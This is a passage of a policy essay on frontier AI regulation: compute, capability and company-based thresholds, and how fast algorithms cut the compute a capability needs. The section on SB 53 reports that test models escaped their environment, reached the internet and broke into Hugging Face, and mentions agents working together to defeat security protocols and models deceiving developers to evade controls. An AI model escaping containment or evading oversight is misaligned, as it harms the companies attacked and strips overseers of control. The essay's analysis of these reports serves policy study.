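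Maldonado accepts that the opposite error also happens. A small model distilled from a large one can reproduce much of its behaviour with a fraction of the compute. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the amendments that aligned it with California's law removed that provision, leaving a gap that lawmakers had already noticed.

She wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. She bases this on the European AI Act, whose definition of high-impact capabilities changes as AI advances. But the Act also supports the defenders of compute thresholds, because it presumes that a model meets the definition if its training compute exceeds a set amount, which companies can calculate for themselves.

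Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, renewed the call for federal legislation in November. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, replied that 10^25 is about a hundredth of the roughly 10^27 FLOP used to train leading models, so the rules would reach smaller firms and independent developers. Large companies can absorb the fixed cost of compliance more easily, which would give them an advantage over the firms trying to catch up.

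Sacks is right about the trend in costs. By Heim and Koessler's figures, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost a little over $3 million at the end of 2026 and about $700,000 in 2031, which many start-ups could afford. Whether they would then face a heavy burden depends on the rest of the law, since a federal law could copy California's revenue test and spare small companies the most demanding duties. His hundredfold gap also applies only to the largest models. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP is at most ten times lower than the compute used for the Claude models that stayed within 10^26.

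Joshua Achiam, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that rules should rest on technical standards rather than FLOP counts. A good standard could specify how a developer should secure its weights or contain a model during testing, which a FLOP count can't do. Standards could replace many of the duties in the current laws, but someone would still have to decide which developers must follow the standards. If every developer must, a university lab faces the same obligations as OpenAI and loses the quick exemption that Yo Shavit cited that same month in defense of compute thresholds.

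### The breakout that SB 53 did not cover

California's law faced its first serious test within a year of taking effect. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that none of this triggered the law's disclosure rules, and that the public learned of the attack because OpenAI chose to reveal it.

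*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports the state's position that the attack did not meet SB 53's "reporting threshold". The text of the law suggests that this threshold is not the 10^26 line, so the episode does not prove that compute thresholds fail.

SB 53 requires a report only after a "critical safety incident". The usual 15 days shrink to 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, as a California Assembly analysis explains. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

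- Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage.
- Theft of a frontier model's weights, or tampering with them, that results in death or injury.
- Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury.
- Deception by a frontier model to get around its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

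Lawmakers foresaw events of this type, and their definition of catastrophic risk explicitly mentions cyberattacks without human supervision and models that evade their developer's control. But they set the required harm so high that a break-in at one company, with nobody hurt, falls far short. The fourth kind of incident comes closest, but a developer could still argue that the models were in a test or that the episode did not materially raise the chance of a catastrophe.

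The stage of development also mattered. A California Legislature analysis of the bill describes the reports as covering incidents "that have materialized as a result of the use of their models", which fits a product with customers better than a model still under evaluation. This wording also fits poorly with the legislature's stated purpose. *California SB 53* (2025) calls timely reporting essential in its findings for telling the authorities about "ongoing and emerging risks", yet most of the duty begins only after someone has died or been injured.

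The compute threshold could have been a second obstacle, because each of these definitions applies only to frontier models. Outsiders can't easily check whether the two OpenAI models had passed 10^26 operations, because AI companies generally don't disclose how much compute they use. In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) urged them to disclose it. If the models were below the threshold, the law did not apply to them. But even if they were at 10^27, the developer had no clear duty to report, because of how the law defines harm. A lower compute threshold would therefore not have closed the gap.

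The proposed changes are consistent with this reading. In August, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend the law to frontier models in training or evaluation. It wanted developers to watch for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information, whether or not anyone is hurt. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed SB 1047 instead of vetoing it. That bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down promptly and to pay for annual audits. It had the same compute threshold as SB 53, so the two differed mainly in the duties they imposed.

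Newsom responded in September with an order to state agencies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) refers to AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat AI companies' security protocols. According to Moses (2026) in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, the order sought recommendations on subjects including mandatory independent verification, auditors inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting.

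The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. According to the summary in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), there have been dozens of recent escapes from test environments. The report's main recommendations are baseline standards set by the state, independent testing throughout training and deployment, expanded incident reporting, and powers to order a shutdown and to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. They do not include a different compute threshold. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study of SB 53 published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace the same month, likewise urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

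The episode is thus weak evidence against compute thresholds themselves. It better supports Hooker's narrower point that lawmakers need to say exactly which risks they care about. California did specify the risks, but it chose harms so large that its early-warning system issued no alert when a warning sign appeared.

### A lower threshold

Legislators also proposed changing the FLOP threshold, although it did not cause this gap. AB 1, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced on 7 December 2026, would rewrite SB 53. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes it as SB 53 with evaluators working inside the companies, real enforcement, tougher rules generally and a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the number Anthropic had proposed. The bill's separate sections on critical safety incidents bear more directly on the events of July than the lower threshold does.

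Algorithmic progress has already undone much of the tightening in the new threshold. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, it fell about thirtyfold between the American order of October 2023 and December 2026. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would then be about as capable as one trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, so AB 1 would be more lenient by this measure than the 10^26 threshold was when it first appeared. At the same rate, legislators would have to make another tenfold cut around the end of 2028 to keep pace.

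Sacks and Maldonado describe the drawback. Most of the models that Kumar and Manning expect above 10^25 by the end of 2028 will be well behind the frontier by then. Mowshowitz replies that AB 1 meaningfully restricts only frontier labs, and finds it odd to call this a gift to the companies that have to comply. Defenders of compute thresholds can accept this remedy more easily than the others because it keeps a figure that developers can calculate before training. But it goes against Heim and Koessler's advice to pair heavier duties with higher thresholds.

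### Capability triggers

In 2024, before he signed a compute threshold into law, Newsom questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations or on "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". Hooker's index and Maldonado's federal definition are both attempts to measure those risks more directly.

A ballot measure proposed for California would have gone further by creating an AI Safety Commission with authority over companies whose systems exceed a capability threshold that the commission itself would define (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026). Specialists could then have revised the test without waiting for the legislature. But a few commissioners would also have had great power over which companies the law covered, and a company that disliked their decision would have had good reason to challenge it in court.

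Defenders of compute thresholds argue that without one, every developer would have to test its model just to learn whether the law applied. Thorough testing is one of the main burdens that a threshold is supposed to spare harmless developers. For this reason, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written after Newsom's veto, calls compute thresholds the best available tool for reducing the burden of regulation.

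Tests are also easier to dispute or manipulate than a FLOP total, and their results arrive late. The two OpenAI models broke out while the company was evaluating them, so a duty triggered by evaluation results would have begun after the attack. A regulator could reduce this problem by testing partly trained versions, though this would require more tests and more access for inspectors.

None of this justifies a compute threshold that excludes the most capable models. A capability test can identify a dangerous small model that a FLOP count would miss. The European Commission's power to designate models below the threshold is a reasonable compromise, provided that officials test some of those models.

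### Triggers based on the company

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, proposed in 2025 that frontier AI rules should apply to companies instead of models, for instance to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research. Much of the danger depends on how a developer behaves, including how well it guards its secrets and how it uses unreleased models. A rule based on one model's training compute is a clumsy way to regulate that behavior.

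The Hugging Face attack illustrates the case for regulating whole companies. OpenAI would have met any plausible size test, and a company-wide rule could have covered its experiments without anyone having to establish how many FLOP each model had used. The rule would still have needed a definition of a reportable incident that included the attack.

There are many ways to decide which companies are large enough. The ballot measure, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, lists these measures of scale:

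| Measure | Amount |
|---|---|
| Market value of a company with substantial AI business | More than $10 billion |
| Capital raised for AI development | More than $1 billion |
| Annual spending on AI research and development | More than $500 million |
| Annual revenue from AI products | More than $500 million |
| Training compute | More than 10^26 FLOP, or an adjusted amount |
| Staff working on AI | More than 500 |

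The variety is useful because each measure has a gap. SB 53's revenue test would miss a start-up that raises several billion dollars and trains very large models before it sells anything. A test of capital raised would cover that start-up, but it could miss an established company that pays for its AI work out of advertising profits.

A threshold based on research spending is harder to evade, because a developer can't stay at the frontier without that spending. SB 27, the other California bill of December 2026, combines a $1 billion spending test with a compute threshold. Lifland and colleagues explain that the spending test counts both computing and staff pay. The compute threshold excludes firms that spend heavily on AI without training large models of their own.

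Defenders of compute thresholds can reply that spending is easier to dispute than a count of operations. A company can argue about whether an engineer works on frontier research or an ordinary product, or move costs to a partner or subsidiary. It can also make a dangerous amount of progress on a budget below the limit. At the falling prices used above, $1 billion spent on renting chips at the end of 2026 would buy about 3 × 10^27 FLOP, three times the figure that Sacks gives for leading models. Few developers could put their whole budget into one run, because they spend a large share of it on staff and experiments, but the amount of compute that a fixed budget buys will keep growing.

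A company-based rule also does not cover a small group that cheaply distils a powerful model or modifies one that someone else has released. Ball and Ramakrishnan may find this gap acceptable, since the largest developers usually reach a new capability first. The gap is more serious for a regulator worried about models helping people make biological weapons.

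## How fast better algorithms lower the compute a capability needs

Compute thresholds and estimates of the compute AGI needs both go out of date as algorithms improve, and researchers disagree widely about how fast that happens. Cotra's 2020 forecast assumed that algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. Genewein and colleagues and the draft treaty both use a factor of three. Published measurements range from less than two to about 60, largely because researchers have measured different things.

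### Halving times and yearly gains

The halving time, h, is the time in which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by half. If the capability costs C0 now, its cost after t years is

C(t) = C0 × 2^(−t/h)

with h also in years. Many researchers instead quote a yearly gain, r, the factor by which the cost falls in one year. The two are related by r = 2^(1/h). A halving time of eight months is two thirds of a year, which gives r = 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The number of years the cost takes to fall tenfold is

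ln 10 / ln r

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, the threshold in California's law. The table shows how long it would be before the same capability took 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold.

| Yearly gain | Halving time | Time to fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Reduction after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 times | 16 months | 4.4 years | 13 times |
| 2.8 times | 8 months | 2.2 years | 180 times |
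| 3 times | 7.6 months | 2.1 years | 240 times |
| 6 times | 4.6 months | 1.3 years | 7,800 times |
| 60 times | 2 months | Under 7 months | 780 million times |

The rate in the bottom row is unlikely to hold for five years. If it did, the compute needed would fall to about 10^17 FLOP, which a single A100 performs in seven minutes. A rate that high might describe a short burst of progress, or how fast imitators catch up with a leader, but it has to slow down eventually.

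The yearly gain is a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match what better methods achieve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, uses invented figures to show how a company might calculate its own. In 2025 the company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP, and in 2026 it trains a better one with 3 × 10^25. From the scaling curve of its 2025 methods, it estimates that those methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or about 3.3. Davidson guesses that the rumours of tenfold yearly gains inside AI companies come from calculations like this, which give higher figures if new methods save more compute on larger runs.

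With 2025 as the reference year, the company's 2026 model has an effective compute (actual compute times the gain) of 3 × 10^25 × 3.3, or about 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the 2025 model's effective compute, although the company used only three times as many operations.

The 10^26 FLOP that the old methods would have needed is the uncertain figure in this calculation. A company has no reason to use that much compute to train a model with outdated methods, so it has to extrapolate from smaller runs. Researchers outside the companies usually can't see those runs and have to infer the gain from whatever models are public.

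### Early measurements on images and text

In a 2020 OpenAI study, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown avoided the extrapolation by measuring how much compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's performance. The compute needed fell by a factor of 44 over seven years, which is about five and a half halvings, or one roughly every 16 months.

The same study found faster progress in translation, where matching a 2014 system took 61 times less compute three years later, or almost four times less each year. Hernandez and Brown had only a few results of this kind, but these suggested that the rate depends on the task. Researchers had been working on image recognition for longer, while neural translation was new.

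*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a later study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed halved every nine months instead of every 16. The study fitted a statistical model to many networks and attributed the improvement about equally to algorithms and hardware.

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues then took the same approach to language models in the 2024 paper. They started from a scaling law and allowed parameters and training data to become more effective each year, so that better methods had the same effect as a larger model or more text. They fitted this formula to more than 200 results published between 2012 and 2023, and found that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This means algorithms became about 2.8 times more efficient each year, with a range of 1.8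 to 5.3, which agrees with the "three times a year" that others commonly assume.

Newer models were usually trained with both more compute and better algorithms, so it is hard to tell from this kind of fit which of the two lowered the loss.

### Capability scores in place of loss

Loss on ordinary text also misses much of what developers do after pretraining. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress by test scores instead. Any single test measures progress poorly over several years, because early models score close to zero and later ones close to 100%. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Their statistical model gives each AI model one number for capability and each test one number for difficulty. An AI model should score about 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability.

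To separate compute from algorithms, they used the formula

capability = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

Here k measures how much capability extra compute adds, and b measures how good the methods are. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta trained models of four sizes with the same methods and data, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 units of capability.

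Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly gain is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it makes a large difference to the result. With the same rise in b, a k of 0.20 would give a gain of 4.4 and a k of 0.12 would give 12. The three Llama families gave quite different answers:

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain | 95% confidence interval |
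|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4 times | 1 to 10 |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5 times | 2 to 10 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20 times | 7 to 50 |

Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to leave it out, so their overall range runs from 1 to 50. They also looked at the models with the highest b at each date, which got the most capability out of their compute but weren't necessarily the most capable overall. This gave a faster rate, a factor of about 9 a year, with a range from 3 to 40. Both calculations assume that algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale.

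The central estimates are two to three times the estimate from loss. Part of the difference comes from reinforcement learning after pretraining, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. For example, according to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. The gap between them is 0.74 units on Ho and colleagues' scale. With a k of 0.168, closing that gap with GPT-4o's methods would take about 80 times as much training compute.

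o3 reasons at length before it answers, so part of that reduction is computation moved from training to inference.

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tested how much progress a measure based on loss would miss, using 19 reasoning models with public weights released between January 2025 and July 2026. With the base model's loss held fixed, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year on Epoch AI's index, about half the 13.3 points a year by which the best open-weight models improved over the same period. The 6.9 points include gains from spending more compute after pretraining, so they aren't a pure measure of better algorithms. But they suggest that the rate of three times a year, which comes from loss, is too low for today's reasoning models.

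### Moving the frontier and catching up with it

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that the compute a capability needs falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The range draws on the 2024 language-model study, a 2026 review by Anson Ho, and a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher, who also led the work on the draft treaty. The figure of 60 comes from Scher's estimate.

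Scher looked at how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls after a model first reaches it. Ho and colleagues' estimate of six measures how much more compute the old methods would have needed to match a new frontier model. Catching up should be easier, because the later developer knows the result is possible and can often learn what works from published methods. When many developers try to catch up, the one that succeeds with the least compute also determines the result, even if most of the others used far more.

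A later developer can also distil a small model from a large one. The small model's own training run may need very little compute, but only because someone else has already used the compute to train the large model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out for this reason. A study that includes them will find a faster fall in the compute needed for old capabilities, but this fall is weak evidence of how much compute new ones will need.

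Forecasters and regulators therefore need different rates. Nobody can distil AGI from a system that doesn't exist yet, so a forecast of the first AGI should use the rate at the frontier. A regulator who wants to stop a dangerous capability from spreading should use the catch-up rate, which includes distillation. If the compute needed falls 60-fold a year, the 10^22 FLOP runs that the draft treaty permits would match today's 10^24 FLOP runs in less than 14 months, instead of a little over four years.

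Developers working at the same time can also be years apart in efficiency. In September 2026 the AI company Magic reported that it had matched the base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model with public weights, using about 50 times less compute. At a threefold efficiency gain per year, a factor of 50 equals about three and a half years of progress. Magic used roughly half the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020.

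The size of the saving also depended on the test. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the loss of several models on text that Magic had kept out of training:

| Model that Magic matched | Private code | Research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 48 times less compute | 45 times less | 127 times less |
| NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 47 times less compute | 35 times less | 15 times less |

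Magic's advantage over one rival was more than eight times its advantage over the other on mathematics, but the two advantages were nearly equal on code. Developers choose training data to improve particular skills, so a single number for a model's efficiency hides large differences between tasks.

### Whether better data counts as a better algorithm

Most measurements of algorithmic progress include improvements in training data, although choosing web pages is different from designing a network. Patel and Han separated the two in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). They took a public training recipe and a public dataset from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models using combinations of them, and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

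At 10^19 FLOP, better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The gains were mostly independent, so together they come to a factor of about 44, coincidentally the same as for AlexNet. Over six years, that is a factor of 1.9 a year. Better models alone would give only 1.24. The 2019 dataset contained about nine billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and approved. Later datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers trained classifiers to pick out the text that would help a model most.

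Patel and Han caution that careful selection of training text may matter less for a large model, which has the capacity to learn from mediocre text too. They also think the efficiency figure understates the value of the work on models, since much of that work has kept large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such work can make a run of 10^25 FLOP possible without saving any compute at 10^19 FLOP.

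A public contest gives a much higher rate at a similarly small scale. Participants in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss fastest on eight H100 chips. Between May 2024 and March 2026, the record became 31 times faster, or about 6.5-fold per year, according to *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT*. But the contest measures time, so it also rewards code that keeps the chips busier without reducing operations. Participants also share one narrow target, and Cotra assumed slower progress than the AlexNet study had found because that study had a narrow target too.

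Here are the results side by side.

| Measurement | What stays fixed | Period | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet's accuracy on images | 2012–2019 | 1.7 |
| Patel and Han | Scores on easy tests, at 10^19 FLOP | 2019–2025 | 1.9 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss on text | 2012–2023 | 2.8 (1.8 to 5.3) |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | Score across 38 tests | Up to 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) |
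| NanoGPT speedrun | Loss of a small model, measured in time | 2024–2026 | 6.5 |
| Ho and colleagues, most efficient models | Score across 38 tests | Up to 2025 | 9 (3 to 40) |
| Scher | A level that earlier models had reached | Estimate from 2025 | Up to 60 |

The studies with later data generally give higher rates, but they also measure different things, so the table can't show whether algorithmic progress has sped up. Researchers would need to apply the same measure to a series of models to find out.

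### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

OpenAI published such a series on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released measurements of how well the company's base models predict text. The measurements are given as perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, as if the model were choosing among about seven equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other AI techniques use the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. He wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure of progress.

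Cotra, now at METR, analysed the record with two colleagues. It covers 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5 in 2022, and gives their loss on OpenAI code held out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), the best fit is two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. METR excluded from the fit an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had also plotted.

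Over a short range, loss falls roughly in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. If loss falls 7.1 times as fast, the yearly growth factor of effective compute is therefore raised to the power of 7.1, rather than multiplied by 7.1. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been growing by a factor of 1.3 a year, it would now be growing by a factor of about 6 a year. If it had been tripling each year, it would now be growing by a factor of about 2,400 a year, which is not believable. So either the base models had been improving very slowly before 2026, or the measurements are misleading.

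There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretrained models had been improving slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in those years came from later stages of training and from reasoning. OpenAI had also stopped increasing the size of its training runs for a time. Epoch AI's article on why GPT-5 took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 explains that the company could get better results sooner by putting more work into the later training of a smaller model.

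Algorithms can improve even while a graph of loss against time stays flat. If a developer reaches the same loss with a tenth of the compute, that is a tenfold algorithmic gain, but the graph shows no change. OpenAI may have used its compute savings in those years to make models cheaper instead of better.

The forum user gw (2026) explains the break without assuming a sudden change in the pace of research. gw notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman then described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as the product of two years of research coming together. Once OpenAI fixed pretraining, it could apply all that research at once and use the larger supply of chips it had built up in the meantime. gw calls this the hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

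If gw is right, the average over the whole period is a better guide to research progress than either of METR's two slopes. Together, the slopes give a fall of about 0.16 from late 2022 to September 2026, or a little over 0.04 a year. This yearly average is about twice the earlier rate and roughly a quarter of the recent one.

Measurement problems could also explain some of the break. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for this. The newer tokenizer tends to produce longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so the loss per token can rise even if the model is no worse. An uncorrected change would hide some of the progress made around 2024 and make the first line too flat, but it would not create the steep fall in 2026.

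Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, raised the further problem that a test made of code may exaggerate the improvement of recent models, because they train on more code. Ivanov measured the loss of open-weight models on code, web pages and other text, and found that the choice of text hardly affected the relationship between loss and capability. This makes Ord's explanation less likely, though OpenAI's models may differ.

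### How much of the fall to credit to algorithms

Separating the effect of better algorithms from that of more hardware requires knowing how much compute went into each model, and OpenAI generally keeps those figures secret. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that OpenAI's total spending on compute grows about threefold a year. The compute used in a single training run can grow much faster if the company had been using only a small part of its chips for pretraining, as gw suggests.

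Two hypothetical cases show how much the answer depends on missing data. At METR's steeper slope, the loss falls by about 0.09 in seven months. Suppose that the gap between the loss and its floor is proportional to effective compute raised to the power of −0.15, a typical exponent in published scaling laws. Suppose also that the newer model used three times as much actual compute as the older one.

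| Gap above the floor at the start | Growth in effective compute | Share from algorithms | Algorithmic gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.8 times | 1.25 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.3 | 11 times | 3.6 times | 9 times |

So the same fall in loss is compatible with slower algorithmic progress than the 2024 study found, or with progress three times as fast. Knowing the loss floor for OpenAI's test text would resolve part of this uncertainty, and knowing how much compute was used to train each model would resolve most of the rest.

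The capability indices do not show the same break, which is another reason for caution. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, describes a possible explanation that METR published as a hypothesis on 5 December. Models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model may not gain as much from long reasoning. If capability has kept to its earlier trend, the sevenfold acceleration in loss does not mean that the compute needed for a given capability is falling correspondingly faster.

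Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 Claude models stayed within 10^26 FLOP is more useful for separating the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, because it puts a ceiling on the compute actually used. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). backslashN says the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, but according to a reply on the same page, the largest Claude models may have exceeded it.

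GPT-4 used about 10^25 FLOP some three and a half years earlier, so most of the 2026 Claude models used at most ten times as much compute. Even if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year, it would have grown about 47-fold over the same period. On that assumption, algorithms contributed more than hardware to the growth in effective compute between GPT-4 and these models. Their contribution would be larger still if efficiency grew sixfold each year.

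The two companies' scientists expect algorithms to improve faster as AI takes over more of the research. McCandlish thinks capability could advance faster even if training runs do not grow much. Lorica reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027. But if gw's explanation is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has used up its backlog of research and spare chips. The unreleased model in OpenAI's record has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the decline had not stopped by November 2026. However, one more model is not enough to distinguish a temporary catch-up from a lasting change in the rate.

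## Whether those savings depend on scale, and how far the requirement could fall

A yearly rate such as "three times" assumes that better methods save the same factor of compute in small training runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and concluded that it is false for the two changes that mattered most. If they are right, forecasters can't divide AGI's compute requirement by three for every year, because the correct divisor depends on the size of the requirement.

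### Many small savings and two growing ones

The 2024 study of language models, with its halving time of eight months, implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the inventions behind this gain, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments in which researchers swap one part of a system for an older version and measure how much worse the system performs.

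On a small transformer, they varied the activation function, the way the network encodes word order, the normalisation of its internal signals, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights). Each modern choice reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate savings, including the one from replacing an older kind of network with a transformer, gives a 21.7-fold saving, but the complete modern model needed only 7.9 times less compute than the old one. Adding published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs, which send each token through only part of the network, raises the 7.9-fold saving to about 76-fold. That still leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

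Most of the missing factor appeared when they varied the size of the models. They trained modern transformers, "retro" transformers with four components returned to an early form, and LSTMs. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. It was a standard design for language before the transformer was introduced in 2017. The models were tiny by current standards, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters.

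For each design, the gap between the loss and its floor shrank smoothly as compute grew. Ten times as much compute closed about 19% of the gap for both kinds of transformer but only 14% for the LSTM. That difference compounds with each tenfold increase, so the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3 and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

The fitted curves give these gains for the retro transformer:

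| Transformer's training compute | Compute an LSTM needs to match it | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10^15 FLOP | 6.5 × 10^15 FLOP | 6.5 |
| 10^17 FLOP | 3 × 10^18 FLOP | 29 |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^21 FLOP | 130 |
| 10^22 FLOP | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 1,300 |

The transformer is the same invention in every row. Only the first row lies within the range of the LSTM experiments, and the last extrapolates the LSTM's curve far beyond that range.

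The other improvement whose savings grow with scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers advised putting most additional compute into larger models. DeepMind researchers showed in 2022 that parameters and data should grow together. For a run of 10^22 FLOP, the older advice leads to a model with about 41 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens, and the newer advice leads to one with about 5 billion parameters trained on 320 billion tokens. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.2 at 10^20 FLOP, 3.4 at 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24. They caution that nobody knows how many developers had followed the older advice.

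At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, these improvements together give a 3,360-fold gain over the LSTM. The transformer contributes a factor of 352, the rebalancing 3.7 and everything else 2.6. The transformer and the rebalancing, whose gains grow with scale, make up 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. Reaching 22,000 would take a further factor of 6.5, which might come from better data or many small inventions.

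### How far to trust the extrapolation

The total depends heavily on the slope of the LSTM's curve. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, while holding the curve to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. They also admit that researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might scale better than theirs.

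In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives the result quite a lot of weight, even though it undercuts the 2024 study he led. But he objects that the first version of the paper extrapolated "heroically" over five orders of magnitude. He points out that AI systems improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute. An old invention whose savings grow with scale can't explain that improvement, because the scale hardly changed. Ho thinks better data explains it more easily.

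I am fairly confident in the direction of the result, but not in its size. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs. The advantage of new optimisers, by contrast, seems to shrink. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) reports that the best ones ran 1.4 times faster than the standard optimiser on models with 100 million parameters but only 1.1 times faster at 1.2 billion. The saving from mixture-of-experts designs may grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat it as a constant factor of two, whereas *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) predicts that it will exceed a factor of seven at 10^22 FLOP and keep growing.

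Careful data filtering may save less compute at larger scales, as Patel and Han suspect. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites a study which found that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. Nobody has published a measurement of the combined savings from all these improvements at the scale of today's largest training runs.

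### Effective compute loses its fixed meaning

Forecasters such as Davidson state AGI's requirement in effective compute, which is actual compute adjusted for the gain from better algorithms. If that gain is the same at every scale, one fixed factor converts actual compute to effective compute, as with miles and kilometres. If the gain grows with scale, the factor depends on how much compute is used.

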